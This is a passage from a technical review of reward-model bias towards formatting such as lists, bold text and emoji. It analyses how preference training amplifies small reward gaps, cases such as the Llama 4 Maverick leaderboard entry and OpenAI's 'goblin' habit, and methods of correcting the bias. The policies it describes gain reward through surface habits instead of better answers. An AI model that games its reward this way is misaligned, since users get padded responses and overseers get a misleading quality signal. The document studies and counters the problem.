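| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

Reward models preferred the longer answer almost twice as often as people did, and the answer with more jargon more than twice as often, so the method can detect a difference between models and people. For structure, Bharadwaj and colleagues plot the human rate and describe it as equal to the models' rate.

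Structure also had the lowest miscalibration of the five features, at about 15% in one part of the paper and 12.6% in another. If the models and the majority of annotators disagreed on at most 15% of pairs, the rates at which they preferred the structured answer can't differ by more than 15 points, so the majority must have preferred it in at least 74.5% of pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn subtle patterns in the data into strong preferences. Across all five features, they found an average correlation of −0.12 between a feature and people's preferences, against +0.36 for the models' preferences. But the negative average doesn't describe structure, which correlated positively with human preference in the training sample and substantially more strongly on the counterfactual pairs. People's preference for structure became clearer when little else differed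 between the answers, as we would expect if reward models were repeating a preference already in the labels.

The researchers suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable to annotators. If so, the counterfactual pairs may overstate how much people care about structure when they read a single answer to get something done. The pay rate implies about four minutes per submission, and a list is easy to take in quickly.

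The possible mistake in the rewriting prompts affects this comparison less than it affects the 89.5% figure, because people and models were given the same texts. The result is still about structure in general, which includes more than lists.

### Why 65.5% and 89.5% are not comparable

The 65.5% is a share of individual choices. People who slightly prefer lists will still often choose the answer without one, but a reward model with the same slight preference can give the list a higher score every time.

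Suppose a reward model adds exactly 0.64 points to any answer that contains a list. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.64 means a 65.5% preference, which would match the labels exactly. But if two answers would otherwise score the same, the one with the list would score higher every time, so counting how often it wins would give 100%.

| What is counted | List preferred |
|---|---|
| One person's choice in each pair | 65.5% |
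| The majority of three people | 72.5% |
| The reward model's higher score | 100% |

The score gap varies from one answer to the next. If it followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.51, the list would score higher in 89.5% of pairs, but the model's average predicted preference for lists across all pairs would still be about 65%.

Differences in content also widen the gap between the two figures, because in natural pairs they often decide the choice regardless of format. If those differences are unrelated to format and have a standard deviation of 2 reward points, people who choose the list in 65.5% of natural pairs would choose it in about 74% of pairs with equal content.

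The bias can also go in the opposite direction if a feature tends to accompany better answers. This may be true of jargon, since labellers chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of discordant training pairs, but Prolific annotators preferred it in only 20.9% of counterfactual pairs. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two groups judged different questions and the rewriting prompt asked for language suited to technical readers. Still, people's preference for jargon fell when the researchers isolated it, unlike their preference for structure.

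Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of how often a single annotator prefers structure. Of the 100 pairs, 95 had a majority for one of the two answers. The paper reports 80.7% agreement on these, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so 40 of the votes were unanimous and 55 were split. If the majority preferred structure as often as the models did, and few annotators voted for a tie, a single annotator chose the structured answer between 70% and 79% of the time.

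That range is much closer to the 65.5% in the training data than the 89.5% is. It also includes the 74% derived from Movva and colleagues' length-controlled estimate for bullet points over paragraphs in Community Alignment. Most of the apparent jump from 65.5% to 89.5% could therefore come from counting majority votes and higher scores instead of individual choices.

### Agreement on individual pairs

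A reward model can favour structured answers as often as people do without distinguishing the cases where structure helps. Low miscalibration is only weak evidence that it can distinguish them, because two judges who both choose the structured answer nearly every time will mostly agree, whatever their choices are based on.

If people also preferred structure in 89.5% of pairs, the observed miscalibration can be compared with two simple alternatives.

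| Model | Miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Always prefers the structured answer | 10.5% |
| Average of the four reward models | 12.6% to 15% |
| Prefers structure in a random 89.5% of pairs | 18.8% |

The reward models did slightly better than random choices at the same rate, but no better than a rule that ignores the question and always picks the structured answer. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error around 12.6% is about 6.5 points, so the data can't reliably separate the three rows. The data show that the models matched people's general preference for structure, but not whether they favour prose on the questions where people prefer it.

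The small sample also limits how precisely the overall rates can be compared. When two judges disagree on 13 to 15 pairs out of 100, chance could hide a difference of about 7 points between their rates. A modest exaggeration is still possible, but not one close to the 26-point difference for length.

### A test that would settle the question

A better test would compare the size of the reward gap with how often people choose the formatted answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap should equal the log-odds of the human choice, meaning the logarithm of the probability of choosing the formatted answer divided by the probability of choosing the plain one. Researchers could check this by fitting

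$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha + \lambda\,\Delta_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a person chooses the formatted answer in pair $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the reward gap. If $\alpha$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1, the model repeats people's preference at the right strength. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, its gaps are twice as large as people's choices justify. A negative $\alpha$ means that people like the format less than the model does, even in pairs where the model sees no difference.

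For example, if individual people choose the structured answer 75% of the time, their log-odds are 1.10. A reward model with an average gap of about 1.10 would repeat that preference, while one with an average gap of 3 would exaggerate it almost threefold, even though both could have a skew of 89.5%.

The test should use individual votes, since majority voting makes a preference look stronger than it is. It also needs a second set of pairs that differ in quality but have the same format, because reward scales differ between models. A model that doubled every reward gap would still rank all responses in the same order. Formatting has too much influence only if the model exaggerates the preference for it more than the preference for quality. In the regression, this would give a smaller $\lambda$ for the format pairs than for the quality pairs.

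Bharadwaj and colleagues already have most of the data this requires for structure. They collected three votes on each pair and computed the reward for both answers, but their measures use only the majority vote and which answer got the higher reward. Three votes are too few to estimate log-odds for a single pair, but a regression can pool all 300.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of the phrase "rather than", shows why a third version of each text would help. After controlling for length, it found that people choosing between two responses reward the phrase at least as much as language-model judges do. Four reward models, all from one family, also scored a sentence higher with a "rather than" clause than without it. But when the researchers replaced the clause with one of the same length that made no contrast, the score still rose by most of the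 same amount, which suggests that much of the gain came from the added length.

A similar test for lists could add a version that puts each item on its own line without a bullet or number. If that version scored almost as high as the list, the models would be rewarding the line breaks. People could judge all three versions too, which would show whether they like lists for the same reason.

### Lists, bold text and emoji

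The evidence that reward models repeat the labels is strongest for lists. People and the Skywork-trained reward models preferred structured answers about equally often on the same pairs, and other datasets suggest a similar human preference. The finding covers short general questions, so these models could still over-reward lists in a letter of condolence or a short story.

For bold text and emoji, Zhang and colleagues report only models' preferences on their counterfactual pairs, not people's. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy measured reward gaps for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which imply how often people would be expected to choose each format. The table compares those predictions with label win rates calculated from Findeis and colleagues' figures for Arena, MultiPref and PRISM.

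| Format | Average reward gap, broad prompts | Human preference the gap implies | Label win rate in natural pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +0.02 | 50% | 58% to 73% |
| Bold | +0.39 | 60% | 56.5% to 76.5% |
| Emoji | −2.20 | 10% | 39% to 55% |

The last column comes from pairs that also differ in content. Its list figure covers only numbered lists, and its bold figure includes italics. The column can't replace a direct test, but it shows where exaggeration is more or less likely.

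For bold, the implied preference falls within the range from natural pairs, so there is no sign that this model exaggerates it. FsfairX's 95.5% win rate isn't evidence of exaggeration either, because even a constant bonus of 0.32 points, the smallest that fits its training data, would produce a 100% win rate. Reward models probably favour bold as people do, but nobody seems to have measured whether they give it the right weight.

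Emoji are the most likely case of exaggeration. FsfairX usually scores the version with emoji lower, while Skywork-Critic almost always prefers it, so at least one of them has learned a preference that people don't have on average. If people are indifferent to emoji, this is true of both models.

The Skywork model's penalty of 2.20 points also looks too large. Differences in content would pull the label win rate in natural pairs towards 50%. But if those differences were as large as in the earlier example, a 10% preference would rise only to about 20%, well below the observed 39% to 55%. Perhaps people dislike emoji but like the friendly tone that often comes with them, so these effects roughly cancel out in natural pairs. Human judgements on pairs that differ only in emoji would settle this. If people chose the version with emoji 30% of the time, the log-odds would be −0.85, and the model's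 penalty would be about 2.6 times too large.

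## How readily do trained policies adopt these formats?

Policies quickly adopt bold text and lists when their reward model favours them. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, three rounds of training raised a language model's use of bold from 0.37% to 26.9% of responses and doubled its use of lists. This can happen even when the reward model favours these formats no more than the labels do, because policy training can turn a mild preference into frequent use. Heavy emoji use in chatbots is harder to explain, because several open reward models penalise emoji and developers have published little about why their models use so many.

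### From a small reward gap to a large change

Training a policy for high reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a problem with an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a format adds a fixed $\Delta$ to the reward, and that formatted and plain responses earn the same rewards otherwise. Adding up the probabilities of all the formatted responses, and of all the plain ones, gives

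$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the share of responses with the format before training and $p^*$ the share under the ideal policy. The odds of using the format are multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

The table applies this to the starting model in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, with $\beta = 0.1$, the value they used for DPO.

| Reward gap | Bradley–Terry preference | Odds multiplied by | Bold, from 0.37% | Lists, from 26.96% |
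|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 1.6 | 0.6% | 38% |
| 0.10 | 52% | 2.7 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 0.32 | 58% | 25 | 8% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 148 | 36% | 98% |
| 1.10 | 75% | 60,000 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The smallest gap that fits the labels for bold in FsfairX's training data is 0.32. This corresponds to only a 58% preference, but it multiplies the odds of bold by 25. A gap of 0.5 raises the share of responses with bold from one in 270 to more than one in three.

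The amplification comes from dividing the reward gap by $\beta$. In the one-feature model, this gap is $\ln(a/b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of discordant pairs in which labellers chose the response with the format and the one without it. The policy's odds of using the format are therefore multiplied by $(a/b)^{1/\beta}$, which is the tenth power of the labellers' odds when $\beta = 0.1$. So a reward model that exactly matches the strength of people's preference can produce a policy that uses the format far more than their choices would suggest.

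Penalties work the same way in reverse. The smallest emoji penalty that fits FsfairX's training data, 0.22 points, would cut the odds of emoji by a factor of nine, so a policy that used emoji in 6% of its responses would then use them in 0.7%.

Real training departs from this formula. It usually stops well before the policy reaches the optimum the formula describes. The reward gap varies between responses, and formatted responses may be better or worse in other respects. The formula also applies to each prompt separately, which matters when a policy's formatting depends on the question. If a policy always used a list for 27% of prompts and never for the rest, no reward gap could change its average. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

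### Four ways to use a reward model

Zhang and colleagues compared one selection method and three training methods.

Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates $n$ responses to each prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. No response can become more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the policy alone.

In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the responses before training begins. Zhang and colleagues had it write five per prompt, used the reward model to rank them, and paired the best with the worst. DPO then raises the probability of the higher-scoring response relative to the lower-scoring one. It uses only the order of the two scores, so a gap of 0.01 points counts as much as a gap of 3.

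Iterative DPO repeats this in rounds. After each round, the newly trained policy writes the responses for the next one.

In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy repeatedly generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes small updates so that responses that scored better than expected become more likely. Unlike DPO as used here, PPO uses the scores themselves, so the size of the reward gap affects the update.

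Iterative DPO and PPO are called online methods because the reward model keeps scoring new responses from the policy as it changes.

### Selecting the best of 256 responses

Best-of-n sampling had a modest effect. Zhang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already formats heavily, and a reward model they had deliberately biased towards both bold and lists. As the number of candidates increased to 256, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

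These increases are small for a choice among 256 candidates. If 42.8% of responses had bold text, independently of each other, a reward model that always ranked bold responses first would select one 99% of the time from only eight candidates. The reward model in the experiment scored the bold version higher in 83% of counterfactual pairs, so its preference was fairly consistent. But the responses to a prompt also differ in content, length and tone, and those differences must usually have outweighed the bonus for bold.

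A preference for formatting probably explains only part of the increase. The shares of bold and lists also rose with the baseline reward model, whose training data contained neither format and which had almost no preference for lists. It probably selected more responses with lists because it rewarded something that tends to come with them, such as length or thoroughness.

Offline DPO gave a similar result. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it on about 59,000 prompts with each of four reward models, and all four resulting policies used more bold text and more lists than before, including the one trained with the baseline model. The researchers conclude that removing formatted responses from the preference data isn't enough to prevent the problem. But some of the extra formatting may simply come with longer or fuller answers.

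### Training from a plain starting point

The main experiment started from Llama-3-8B-SFT, which had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. It rarely used bold, so there was more room for change. All three training methods used the same doubly biased reward model and about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000 so that it needed no more scores from the reward model than offline DPO.

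The table also includes two public models that other groups trained from the same starting point. The last column gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Policy | Bold | Lists | Odds of bold multiplied by | Odds of lists multiplied by | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 26.96% | – | – | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 12 | 2.2 | 21.42% |
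| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 99 | 3.4 | 33.06% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 79 | 2.4 | 28.76% |
| RLHFlow iterative DPO (public) | 41.5% | 48.74% | 191 | 2.6 | 31.3% |
| OpenRLHF PPO (public) | 7.85% | 57.44% | 23 | 3.7 | 33.39% |

All five trained policies use more bold and more lists than the starting model. Bold increased far more than lists in relative terms, although the reward model's counterfactual win rates for the two were almost equal. The reward gap for bold may have been larger, since a win rate doesn't measure the size of the gap. The use of lists may also depend more on the question, which would limit how much their average share can change.

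The multipliers for bold are rough because they start from very few responses. The percentages are consistent with counts over the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, which would make the starting share of 0.37% just three responses. The true starting share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.1%, and the multiplier for iterative DPO anywhere from about 30 to 500. The increase is still far too large to be due to chance.

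Zhang and colleagues conclude that both online methods, PPO and iterative DPO, lead to more formatting than offline DPO. The results clearly support this for bold text, but for lists they do so only for iterative DPO, because PPO's 46.9% and offline DPO's 44.8% are within sampling error of each other. The paper also reports only one run per method.

PPO started with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, a tenth of the value used for DPO. Under the formula, a reward gap of 0.05 would then raise bold to 36%. Bold reached only 22.7% with PPO, so either the average gap was tiny or, more likely, training ended long before the policy reached the optimum.

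The public models are useful because, as far as is known, nobody biased their reward models on purpose. RLHFlow's policy comes from the same 2024 paper as RLHFlow-Preference-700K, a dataset in which 2.40% of chosen responses contain bold text. The policy's reward model probably learned from that data, yet two in five of the policy's responses contain bold text. OpenRLHF's policy uses little bold text but the most lists of any model in the table. Different reward models and algorithms can thus lead the same starting model to quite different styles.

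These shares measure only whether a response contains any bold text or list. A policy can keep adding more of either after nearly every response has some.

### Why online methods go further

A policy can learn to use a format only if the format appears in the responses it is trained on. With bold in 0.37% of responses and five responses per prompt, the chance that at least one of the five has bold text is

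$$1 - (1 - 0.0037)^5 \approx 1.8\%$$

Of 60,000 prompts, only about 1,100 would have a response with bold text for offline DPO to learn from, and fewer if bold tends to appear in several responses to the same prompt. This number stays fixed throughout training because the starting model wrote all the responses in advance.

Iterative DPO starts from the same position. Zhang and colleagues found that after its first round, on 20,000 prompts, the policy used about as much bold and as many lists as the offline DPO policy did after all 60,000. But that policy then writes the responses for the second round. If it uses bold in 4.2% of them, about 19% of prompts, or roughly 3,900 of the next 20,000, will have bold in at least one of their five responses, compared with about 370 prompts in the first round. Each round therefore makes the format easier to learn in the next.

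Iterative DPO also had a weaker penalty, which complicates the comparison. Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest policy at the start of each round, so the penalty only discouraged change since the previous round. If every round reached its ideal policy, the odds would be multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ three times, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by three. A reward gap of 0.1 would raise bold from 0.37% to 1.0% in one round and to 6.9% in three. The experiment can't separate the effect of the weaker penalty from that of fresh responses.

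At the other extreme, training can't reinforce a format that the policy never produces. In the formula, odds of zero remain zero whatever the reward gap. Language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability, so the practical limit is the number of responses that training samples. Suppose a policy used emoji in one response in a million. If training generated 300,000 responses for 60,000 prompts, there would be only a 26% chance that any of them contained emoji, so training might never reinforce emoji even if the reward model scored them highly.

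This limit applies when a policy learns from its own responses. Developers can avoid it by adding examples from people or other models. A starting model trained on such examples will already use the format sometimes.

### Did the answers also improve?

As formatting increased, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 also rose, from 10.2% for the starting model to 20.72%, 28.34% and 33.06% after successive rounds of iterative DPO. Some of the extra bold text and lists may therefore be part of answers that were better organised or more complete. Zhang and colleagues also don't report the same training with their baseline reward model, which would show how much formatting appears without the planted preference.

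However, AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length but not formatting, and GPT-4 favours bold text and lists, so a policy could raise its score partly by adopting them.

Tests with objectively checkable answers changed much less:

| Policy | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.9% | 30.0% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 79.4% | 31.4% | 63.4% |
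| Iterative DPO | 80.5% | 30.7% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 73.6% | 30.6% | 64.0% |

Training tripled the AlpacaEval win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, but changed mathematics and programming scores by at most four percentage points. This suggests that training changed how the policies answer more than what problems they can solve. The AlpacaEval gains could still reflect real improvement, since a model can become better at explaining things without becoming better at arithmetic.

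Heavy use of bold isn't necessary for a high score either. OpenRLHF's policy has a slightly higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate than RLHFlow's (33.39% against 31.3%) and uses less than a fifth as much bold.

### Emoji in leaderboard models

Zhang and colleagues experimented only with bold text and lists. For emoji, the closest evidence is their preprint's count of formats in the AlpacaEval answers of five models that ranked highly in 2024.

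| Model | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-it | 53.63% | 67.50% | 0.38% |
| Storm-7B | 83.60% | 66.34% | 1.74% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 86.88% | 79.38% | 6.00% |
| Gemma-2-9B-SimPO | 90.93% | 76.27% | 4.10% |
| Gemma-2-9B-WPO-HB | 96.40% | 81.99% | 8.94% |

The last two models are versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, one trained further with SimPO and the other with WPO, which are both variants of DPO. SimPO uses no reference model, and WPO gives some preference pairs more weight than others. Both versions use more bold than the original, which already used it in 87% of its answers. Emoji became more common after WPO and less common after SimPO.

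The changes in emoji use are small in absolute terms. Out of about 800 answers per model, the original model used emoji in 48, the SimPO version in 33 and the WPO version in 72. The fall after SimPO could be chance, while the rise after WPO is a little larger than chance would usually produce. The two versions may also have been trained on different data, so the comparison can't show whether a reward for emoji, the algorithm or the data caused the difference.

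So preference training doesn't consistently raise or lower emoji use, which fits the disagreement among reward models. A model's starting rate of emoji use also matters. Gemma-2-9B-it used emoji about 16 times as often as Llama-3-8B-it, so the same reward for emoji would reinforce them far more often in Gemma.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

The best-known emoji-heavy model of 2025 was the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, it ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users then noticed that Meta's public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the LMArena entry.

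LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, including prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version later entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

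The model's tuning is a documented part of the cause. LMArena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Meta called it a chat-optimised version, one of several it was testing, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

Neither account explains where the emoji came from. Meta may have used a reward model that favoured them, chosen among finished versions by how well they did with voters, or trained on cheerful examples. All three would count as optimising for human preference, but only the first involves a reward model's bias towards a format.

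It is also uncertain how much the emoji helped. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji count and emotional tone to the regression that adjusts its leaderboard for style. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose style is more neutral, rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive tone still had a strong effect in a regression that included emoji count. Emoji may therefore have seemed to help partly because of the tone around them, which would fit Arena users' preference for an informal style. Arena warns that its analysis is observational and that answers with a positive tone may also be better answers.

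OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025 and listed "Fewer emojis" among the changes. Willison (2025) noted that the updated model had just reached second place on LMArena, behind Gemini 2.5. This shows that a model could rank near the top while using fewer emoji than before. It doesn't show that voters prefer fewer emoji, because the update also improved coding and instruction-following.

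### What OpenAI has disclosed about its own models

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record several deliberate changes to ChatGPT's formatting. In January 2025, GPT-4o became "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage", particularly when the user also used emoji. Two months later, the update that Willison described reduced emoji and Markdown hierarchies to make answers less cluttered. By January 2026, users could adjust emoji use in their settings. In May 2026, an update to GPT-5.5 Instant reduced long and bullet-heavy responses.

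The notes don't give the cause of the earlier excess or the method used to correct it, but they show that OpenAI monitors formatting and can change it in either direction within weeks. The increase in emoji in GPT-4o was at least partly deliberate, since OpenAI announced it as an improvement and asked users for their opinion.

Formatting could also change without anyone choosing it. In August 2024, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer in its experiments, but wrote that it could not yet describe in detail how the responses differed. If users like bold text or lists, selecting versions by user preference would favour models that use more of them. This may have happened with the August 2024 update, but that is conjecture.

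The clearest documented case of a reward spreading a surface habit in a deployed model is ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", making the word almost 80 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

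OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs for the same task with and without either "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with these words. This links a particular reward to a particular habit, which nobody outside Meta can do for Maverick's emoji. The figure isn't a counterfactual win rate, because the outputs differed in other ways and the percentage is a share of datasets, not of output pairs.

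The habit also spread to responses where that reward had never applied. Creature words became more common with the Nerdy prompt, and by nearly the same proportion without it. The odds formula doesn't allow for this because it treats each prompt separately, while a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. A reward for bullet points in how-to answers could likewise add bullet points to letters of condolence.

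OpenAI describes a second way for a habit to pass from one model to the next. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the company found many creature words in the examples used for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. In the formula, reusing outputs raises $p_0$, the next model's starting share, so a habit can persist after developers remove the reward that created it. Bold text, lists and emoji could spread in the same way, although no developer appears to have published a comparable investigation of them.

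## What reduces the reliance, and at what cost?

Several corrections greatly reduce reward models' bias towards bold text, lists or elaborate answers, and the best of them lower scores on general benchmarks only slightly. The main danger is overcorrection, which leads some models to score a short or plain answer above a better one and others to stop favouring structure that readers also like.

### Deleting the formatted pairs

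The simplest correction is to delete every training pair in which either response has bold text or a list. In the one-feature model, this leaves no discordant pairs, so the labels no longer raise or lower the weight. Zhang and colleagues tried it on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Without correction, their reward model scored the bold version higher in 89.0% of counterfactual pairs and the version with a list higher in 92.5%. Deletion reduced these rates to 49.0% and 52.5%.

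Deletion removed 57% of the pairs, and average accuracy across the four RewardBench categories fell from 84.5% to 78.4%. The researchers attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. That is plausible, but they don't report a model trained on a random 43% of the pairs, which would show whether losing the formatted examples itself lowered accuracy.

Lists probably account for most of the deleted pairs. Based on how often each format appears in UltraFeedback, deleting only the pairs with bold text would remove at most 5.8% of the data, and deleting only those with emoji at most 2.1%. Deletion could therefore correct for rare formats while removing little data, although Zhang and colleagues don't test it on a rare format alone.

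They also conclude that some bias survives deletion. Their evidence is that the filtered baseline from the experiment with planted pairs preferred the bold version in 115 of 200 pairs (57.5%). A model with no preference would land at least that far from 100, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The model with a 49.0% win rate, which had much the same training, preferred the bold version in 98 of 200. The two results combined give 53%, which is compatible with no preference for bold. The win rates for lists (51.0% and 52.5%) are also compatible with no preference.

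A stronger reason to doubt deletion is the earlier finding that a policy trained with the filtered reward model still used more bold text and lists. This may be because deletion leaves any preference for longer or fuller answers in place.

### A separate score for formatting

Zhang and colleagues' second correction keeps all the data. The reward model produces two scores for each response, $r^A$ for quality and $r^D$ for the format, and their sum has to predict the labels. An extra term in the loss steers the format's influence into the second score:

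$$\mathcal{L}_C = \big|\rho(r^A, k)\big| - \rho(r^D, k)$$

Here $k$ is the number of bold words or list items in each response, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of responses. The term is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with $k$ and the format score follows $k$ closely. The term has a weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

| Correction | Bold win rate | List win rate | RewardBench average |
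|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Deletion | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Two scores, for bold | 56.0% | – | 76.1% |
| Two scores, for bold, reordered batches | 54.5% | – | 85.6% |
| Two scores, for lists | – | 57.0% | 85.5% |
| Two scores, for lists, reordered batches | – | 54.0% | 86.1% |
| Two scores, for both, reordered batches | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

In its basic form, the method works well for lists but badly damages the reward model when applied to bold. The reason is that bold is rare. If no response in a batch has any, every $k$ is zero and the correlation is undefined. If exactly one response has some, the correlation with the quality score reduces to

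$$\rho = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s\sqrt{n-1}}$$

where $r_i$ is that response's quality score, $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the batch, and $n$ is the number of responses. The only way to bring this to zero is to move the one bold response to the average, however good or bad it is. If it was the best answer in the batch, the model learns to underrate it.

How often this happens depends on how many responses each correlation covers, which the paper doesn't specify. If each covered eight responses, and bold text and lists were as common as in UltraFeedback's chosen responses, 77% of groups would contain no bold text, but only 3% would contain no lists.

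Reordering the pairs fixes most of the problem. The researchers put pairs that contain the format in the same batches and skip the extra term in batches without it. Each correlation is then calculated from several formatted responses of varying quality. For bold, this raised the RewardBench average by 9.5 points, to slightly above the uncorrected model's.

The paper seems to name the wrong score as the one used for evaluation. It defines $r^A$ as quality and $r^D$ as format, then states that only $r^D$ is used as the reward. The reported results almost certainly come from $r^A$. A model that scored by $r^D$ would favour bold almost every time, but the reported rate is 54.5%. The method also follows *ODIN* (2024), which trains one score to correlate with length and another not to, then discards the length score before reinforcement learning.

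The RewardBench averages can't show every drawback because Zhang and colleagues first removed the test pairs in which only one response had bold text or a list. Losing a useful preference for formatting would matter most in those pairs.

They report no policy trained with the corrected reward model, but they used it to re-rank eight leading models on the AlpacaEval prompts. All four Llama models fell, and all four models based on Claude or GPT-4 rose. Formatting had apparently helped the Llama models, but there are no human judgements to show which ranking is better.

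### Retraining on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues correct a reward model by fine-tuning it on pairs in which the rejected response has a list. To make these pairs, they take Skywork pairs in which neither response has a list, leave the chosen response unchanged, and have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected one to add a list. They mix in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual. They do the same for the other four features in their study.

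Averaged over the five features, the models' disagreement with the majority of human annotators fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. The improvement came from vagueness (down 22.8 points), jargon (down 17.1) and length (down 3.4). For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. With 100 test pairs, this rise could be chance, but it is also expected, because the uncorrected models already preferred structure about as often as people did, and training them against it could only move them away from human preferences.

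The one-feature model shows how this happens. In the invented dataset, bold text won 30 discordant pairs and lost 10.

| Added pairs | Won / lost | Weight for bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 10 | 1.10 |
| 20 in which bold loses | 30 / 30 | 0 |
| 40 in which bold loses | 30 / 50 | −0.51 |
| 40 ties | 50 / 30 | 0.51 |

Enough examples in which the response with a feature loses will turn any preference for that feature into a dislike. In practice, these examples have a weaker effect because the chosen response was already better, and its quality explains part of the label. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so ties can weaken a preference but never reverse it. *Patterning in Practice* describes a proof by Moya and colleagues that adding ties between equally good responses that differ only in the unwanted feature makes a simplified model less vulnerable to that feature without harming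 what it learns about quality.

He and colleagues also add unwanted features to rejected responses, but first use their explanation method, RewardExplainer, to find those features. From 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, it identified six features worth correcting, including padding, prestigious wording and overconfident phrasing, but not lists, bold text or emoji.

The control in this experiment is a copy of each reward model fine-tuned on ordinary preference data, in the same amount as the targeted data. Each cell gives accuracy before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on ordinary data, and after fine-tuning on targeted data.

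| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench (general ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8% | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4% | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7% | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5% | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0% | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6% | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% of the gain for FsfairX and 71% for RM-Mistral-7B. In that benchmark's style category, targeted data did no better than ordinary data for any of the three models. Comparing only the scores before and after retraining may therefore overstate a correction's effect, because it includes gains that more ordinary data would also have produced.

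### Suppressing format signals inside the model

Two methods leave the reward model's parameters alone and change its internal activity while it scores a response.

*SteerRM* uses the sparse autoencoders described earlier. As the reward model reads a response, an autoencoder converts the activity of an early layer into features. The method sets the selected format features to zero, and the autoencoder converts the rest back into layer activity. The standard version sets only ten features to zero. The table gives the change in accuracy on RM-Bench, in percentage points.

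| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | −6.7 | −2.2 | +7.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −5.6 | −0.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −3.6 | −0.7 | +6.3 |
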